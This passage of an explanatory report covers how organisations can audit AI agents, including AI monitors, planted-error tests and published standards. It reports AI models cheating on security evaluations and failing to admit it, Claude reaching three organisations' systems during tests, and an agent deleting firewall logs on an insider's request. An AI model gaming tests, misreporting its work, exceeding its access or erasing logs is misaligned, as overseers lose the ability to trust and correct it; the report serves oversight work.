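This arguably counts as checking, because people have always worked from selected evidence. A treasurer who looks into a payment because the bank's software flagged it has still checked the payment. Requiring her to find it unaided would make the check worse, since the monitor in the example above helps her find more bad actions in less than half the time. At the scale of 481 million transcripts, people would read almost nothing without selected evidence.

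One objection is that the monitor may share the agent's errors. Suppose the charity's monitor runs on the same model as its assistant. If the assistant is told to move a meeting to three o'clock and enters "15:00 UTC" in the calendar, the monitor may pass the change for the same reason that the assistant made it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a developer who uses the same model to label data and then audit it is grading that model's own outputs. They add that models from different companies may agree because they share preferences, so buying the monitor from another vendor would probably help but wouldn't guarantee an independent check.

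Asking the agent to check itself is an even weaker check. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each and caught all five cheating. When the institute asked the models about it, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute now combines an AI monitor with manual review.

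The other argument against using an AI monitor is that somebody has to check the monitor. Adding a second monitor doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to check that one too. A person can stop this regress, but not by sampling the records that the monitor passed. In the example of 100,000 actions, the monitor missed one bad action among about 99,000 unflagged ones. A trustee who read 300 of those at random would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

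She would learn much more by planting known errors, as the director might do to test the treasurer. If she added 20 bad entries to a copy of the log and the monitor flagged 18, she could be about 95% confident that it catches between 68% and 99% of errors like those. The range is wide and the test covers only mistakes she thought of, but it would expose a monitor that catches almost nothing. She should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the assistant's model. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that the assistant's behavior changes as soon as a new model goes live, but the monitor's rules still fit the old model until someone updates them.

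Both arguments against are reasons to test a monitor and choose it carefully, but they don't show that a person must do all the noticing. A monitor can meet the test of noticing if it catches enough planted errors and its alarms reach a named person in time to act. It can't meet the test of judging, because the rule exists so that someone responsible for the charity's work decides whether an action was proper, and she can't do that if the monitor closes its own alarms.

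The trustee should also get the original records with every alarm, so that she can judge it for herself. For the email to Sam, she would need the instruction, the message and the relevant line of the case notes. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that people who review an agent's code tend to go along with the agent's own explanation of it, and a confident summary from a monitor could easily have the same effect. Naagarajan and Streif add that the alarms themselves belong in the audit trail, so that deleting or filtering them leaves a trace.

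## What do companies and governments require before an agent gets access?

Nobody requires the charity to plant errors in its logs or read the case-note entries every day. Its trustees might reasonably look for an outside standard, and several companies and governments have published them. Most of these standards include keeping logs and putting a person in charge, but few make access conditional on someone being able to notice and judge what the agent did. Those that come close are only advice. The main binding law, the EU's AI Act, covers a narrow set of uses and won't apply to them until December 2027 at the earliest.

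### Google's three principles

Google's 2025 framework has three principles for companies that build agents. First, every agent must have a known set of people who control it, and its software must be able to distinguish their instructions from any other text it reads. Second, developers must limit the agent's powers to suit its purpose. Third, the agent's actions must be observable, and so must its planning where feasible.

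Díaz and colleagues want developers to meet the third principle by logging the inputs an agent receives, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes, the outputs it produces and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. The log entry for the moved volunteer meeting would meet most of these requirements because it included the instruction, the tool, the parameters and the result. Developers must also protect any sensitive data in the logs.

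They should also describe each action in advance, including whether it changes anything and whether it handles sensitive data. Software outside the model can then apply rules to the action. In one example, the software blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. Under those limits, the charity's assistant could order $80 of paper bags without asking, and the treasurer would see the payment on her next visit.

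The framework from Díaz and colleagues, which they call "aspirational", tells developers how to build an agent. A developer could follow all of it and still sell the agent to a customer who never reads the log. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* turns similar ideas into seven questions, one of which is whether an agent keeps a clear record that users and operators can audit. Someone who answers "no" gets an explanation of why logs help but can still connect the agent.

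Google Cloud comes closer to setting a condition when it advises organisations to break an agent's work into smaller tasks for several agents if the work becomes too complex for a person to oversee. Each agent would then be easier to check, but someone would have to trace the handoffs between them, which can be harder than checking one complicated agent.

### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton's team at Anthropic reviews each proposed agent before it gets access. The table compares the team's answers for its incident-response agent with the likely answers for the charity's assistant.

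| Question | Anthropic's incident-response agent | The charity's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What content could an outsider have tampered with? | None; it reads only the company's own logs and Slack | Any email, since anyone can write to the charity |
| What can it do, and under whose identity? | Read production logs, post in Slack and write new documents, under its own account | Move meetings, draft messages and email volunteers, as the office manager |
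| How bad could the worst outcome be? | Mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted Slack channel | A family's case notes in a stranger's inbox |
| Can staff see its actions and tell them apart from a person's? | Yes, in the system the security team already monitors | Partly; the drive's log shows the office manager's name, perhaps with the app's |

The questions have no pass mark. Clinton advises security teams to look for the conditions under which they would approve an agent, and to give it only the abilities it needs to finish the task. Anthropic normally enables an agent for a small group first, watches what it does and then expands access. The charity might let its assistant draft any email, but not send email or open the case notes.

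Visibility is only one of the four answers, so a good answer to another question can make up for poor records. A team might reasonably approve an agent with hardly any log if the worst it could do is misread the volunteer rota. But a team could also accept poor records for a more powerful agent because it had persuaded itself that serious harm was unlikely. For Anthropic's own Cowork, the answer to the fourth question would have been mixed, since the company's formal audit logs didn't cover it when Clinton published the list.

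The second question matters partly because it affects who is accountable for the result. The incident-response agent has its own account for a single job. An employee who uses Cowork at her desk lends it her credentials and remains accountable for what it does. Clinton worries most about the arrangement in between, in which an agent uses someone's authority in systems that the person isn't watching. The charity's assistant does this when it sorts the office manager's inbox while she is in a meeting.

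### A Slack message that led to a code change

The table included the worst outcome that Clinton's team could think of. In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent then delegated writing a fix for a fault to a second agent. This changed the worst case, because a line from the production logs could now end up in a proposed code change.

Clinton concludes that a team should limit what an agent can reach and do, rather than rely on what the team believes the current model is capable of. If his team had given the agent wide access to production because Opus 4 couldn't diagnose a fault by itself, the upgrade would have made that assumption false without changing any permission that would prompt a new review. The limits the team did set still held, because an agent without a tool for deleting things can't delete them, however capable it is.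 Similarly, the charity shouldn't open its donor database to the assistant because the assistant seems too clumsy to misuse it.

Those limits have to cover any second agent that takes requests from the first. Posting in Slack looked like a minor permission, but one of the agents that took requests there could write code. A person checked the fix because the second agent's work required human review. If that agent had been allowed to deploy its code without review, the outcome could have been much worse.

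The incident-response agent read only internal material and still did something nobody had foreseen. This fits badly with another of Clinton's recommendations, to move quickly when an agent reads nothing an outsider could have written, because the risk specific to agents is then "near zero".

This is also a single case, which Anthropic chose for a guide that encourages customers to adopt agents. Clinton reports that the surprise ended well, but not how many other agents passed the same review and later caused trouble. He published the guide on 17 July 2026, six days before Anthropic began the search that revealed Claude had got into three organisations' systems during tests. The review may not have covered those tests, but Anthropic had transcripts of every run. A reviewer who checked only that the records existed would have been satisfied, even though nobody was reading them closely enough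 to spot the problem.

### OpenAI's advice and its own product

OpenAI proposed a version of the rule in 2023, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) summarises the proposal as recommending that developers make some actions impossible for an agent, require a person's approval for others, and give users an "action ledger" of what the agent has done. Users can then audit this record without the delay of approving every step. The charity is considering much the same arrangement, in which the office manager would approve fewer actions and somebody would read the record instead.

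In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI wants every access request to establish who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within which limits, and how another system can verify and audit all this. Of the company documents, this guide comes closest to making auditability a condition of access, because it includes it in the request itself.

If the office manager wants to connect the assistant to the accounts, she might explain in her request that it will enter supplier invoices for her but can't pay them, and that its entries will appear under its own name so the treasurer can compare them with the paper invoices. If she couldn't arrange for the entries to appear under the assistant's name, the treasurer would have good reason to refuse.

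The guide also says that before an organisation expands an agent's access, it should confirm that someone has approved the new authority and that its monitoring and recovery plans still work. If a read-only connector gains an action that changes data, the organisation should block that action until the responsible person has reviewed it.

Security teams should also be able to stop an agent and revoke its credentials, which OpenAI treats as separate jobs. A credential the assistant has already passed to another service may still work after the office manager stops the assistant, and a task already running may continue after she revokes the credential.

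OpenAI's controls for its own workspace agents are looser than this advice. According to an OpenAI overview dated April 2026, actions that change something need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change this setting. Administrators decide which apps and actions are available. They can retrieve the trace of every run, each agent's full configuration, and a log of every change to that configuration.

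Those records are good, but an administrator can apparently turn on a connector without naming anyone to read them. OpenAI leaves that to the customer, and advises administrators to decide how to handle review, approval, rollback and incidents before they widely release any agent that can make changes in external systems.

### Harvard's approved connectors

Harvard University staff may use only approved connectors for university work. *AI Connectors*, a page from the university's IT department (HUIT), lists 15, including Gmail, Google Drive and Notion. Each connector is approved only for particular AI tools, so staff can use GitHub with four of the approved tools but Notion with only one. Anyone can request a review of a connector that isn't on the list.

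HUIT reviews each connector's security, privacy and contractual protections. Its published criteria don't mention logs or whether anyone could check an agent's actions, although a security review may well cover both. HUIT also tells staff to find out what a connector can access and do before enabling it.

A list like this is easy to follow, and people who have somewhere to ask may be less likely to connect a service in secret. But it approves Gmail as a whole, without separating drafting from sending, and doesn't show whether HUIT has turned off individual actions. The charity could make a similar list with added columns for the actions it has enabled and the person who checks them.

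### The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk uses

A company can change its own policy at any time, but the EU's AI Act is binding. However, the Act's rules on logs apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. For example, the articles below would apply to a food bank in Dublin if it used an assistant to rank candidates for a paid job, but not if it used the assistant only to move meetings.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
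|---|---|---|
| 12 | The developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | The developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it, stop it and override or reverse its output |
| 19 | The developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

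If the vendor hadn't intended the assistant for hiring, Article 25 could also give the food bank the developer's duties. A small organisation could therefore take on far more duties than it expected by using a tool it already had for a new purpose.

The AI Act bars developers from selling a high-risk system in the EU unless it can keep logs. This requirement applies to the product, and customers don't have to show that each permission they grant is auditable. The Act also requires people to oversee and monitor the system, but its articles on logging, oversight and monitoring set no general limit on how long a bad action may go unnoticed.

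Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. An organisation can keep them longer, but data-protection law may limit how long it can keep the personal information in them.

The duties for uses such as hiring were originally due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

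### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

Governments have also published broader, non-binding advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. This is stricter than a rule based on auditability, because if the charity followed this advice, it couldn't let its assistant open the case notes, however good its logs were.

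This document describes "rigorous monitoring and human oversight", along with strong governance and explicit accountability, as essential prerequisites. It comes closer than the other official documents to making auditability a condition of access. However, its appendix of prerequisites for introducing agents covers measures such as least privilege, short-lived credentials and tested incident response plans, but not audit logs. Logs appear only in the main text, as recommended practice for people who build and run agents.

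Some of those recommendations would suit a small office, such as preventing an agent from writing to its own logs and having a person review any request to delete them. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

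The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Those people should classify each action by its likely impact and how easy it is to reverse. The charity could do this for its whole list of tools in an hour or two.

The agencies acknowledge that comprehensive logging is hard. Logs of an agent's reasoning and background material can be very large and contain much repetition, so a reviewer may struggle to find anything useful in them. The agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis.

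On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to ensure that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. It also suggested alerts for unusual behaviour. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends making a person accountable for an agent's behaviour and supporting that accountability with records that others can review. Both agencies recommend more than keeping a log, but in these passages neither tells organisations to deny an agent access if they can't meet these standards.

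### The Singapore Consensus and NIST

The Singapore Consensus is also voluntary. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on agents lists auditability as the third of ten principles. Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

Continuous monitoring belongs to a separate principle from auditability, and whether people can understand an agent's decisions belongs to a third, "legibility". An organisation could therefore satisfy much of the auditability principle by keeping excellent records that nobody reads. It would need to meet all three principles to pass the tests of recording, noticing and judging. The auditability principle calls for tamper-evident logs and alerts based on them, but it doesn't make either a condition of access.

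Under Bengio and colleagues' principle on human oversight, an organisation can relax its approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This works only if somebody is looking for mistakes. If nobody noticed the assistant's errors, its record would look perfect, and the charity might give it more access.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify agents and establish what they are authorised to do. Bengio and colleagues cite a project on this at NIST's cybersecurity centre and an AI Agent Standards Initiative that began in 2026. Neither makes auditability a condition of access. But if the work produces common standards, a drive's log might one day show that the assistant opened a file on the office manager's behalf, instead of making it look as if she opened it herself.

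NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system, based on its performance, capabilities and risks. An organisation could easily add auditability to those criteria.

According to Bengio and colleagues, China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. The platform would help establish whose agent had acted, but someone would still need the agent's logs to learn what it had done.

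### How many organisations can audit every action?

Many organisations fall short of this advice. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% of respondents therefore claimed visibility without being able to audit every action.

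The two answers are compatible, because a security manager may know which systems an agent can reach without having a record of every file it opens. Auditing "every action" is also a demanding standard, and an organisation may not need to audit trivial actions. But the 49% may be too high, since respondents were judging their own organisations. Salt Security's much lower figure of 12.5% came from asking about a stricter standard, the ability to trace every agent's full path.

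Many organisations seem to have granted access before they could check it. Of the 1,100 decision-makers, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action.

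Respondents also named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, thinks this is because such limits are hard to write and nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent. He says organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

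Illumio is probably the survey's sponsor. Help Net Security doesn't name a sponsor, but the only person it quotes is Illumio's Nandakumara. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits from the finding that organisations neglect such restrictions.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of respondents must therefore have been in both groups. Rules for granting access can't stop agents that people connect without asking for approval.

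When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of respondents in the same survey automatically block the action, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry. In that last group, the harm from an improper action depends largely on how soon someone reads the entry.

Nandakumara advises organisations that already run agents to start by restricting the one that can reach data they must not lose. They should write down the three or four things it needs to do and limit it to those. He also thinks that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in use, and that the owner should be whoever approved the work it does. At the charity, the first agent to restrict is the assistant that can open the case notes. The office manager uses it every day, but if the director approved that access, the director should answer for what the assistant does with the notes.
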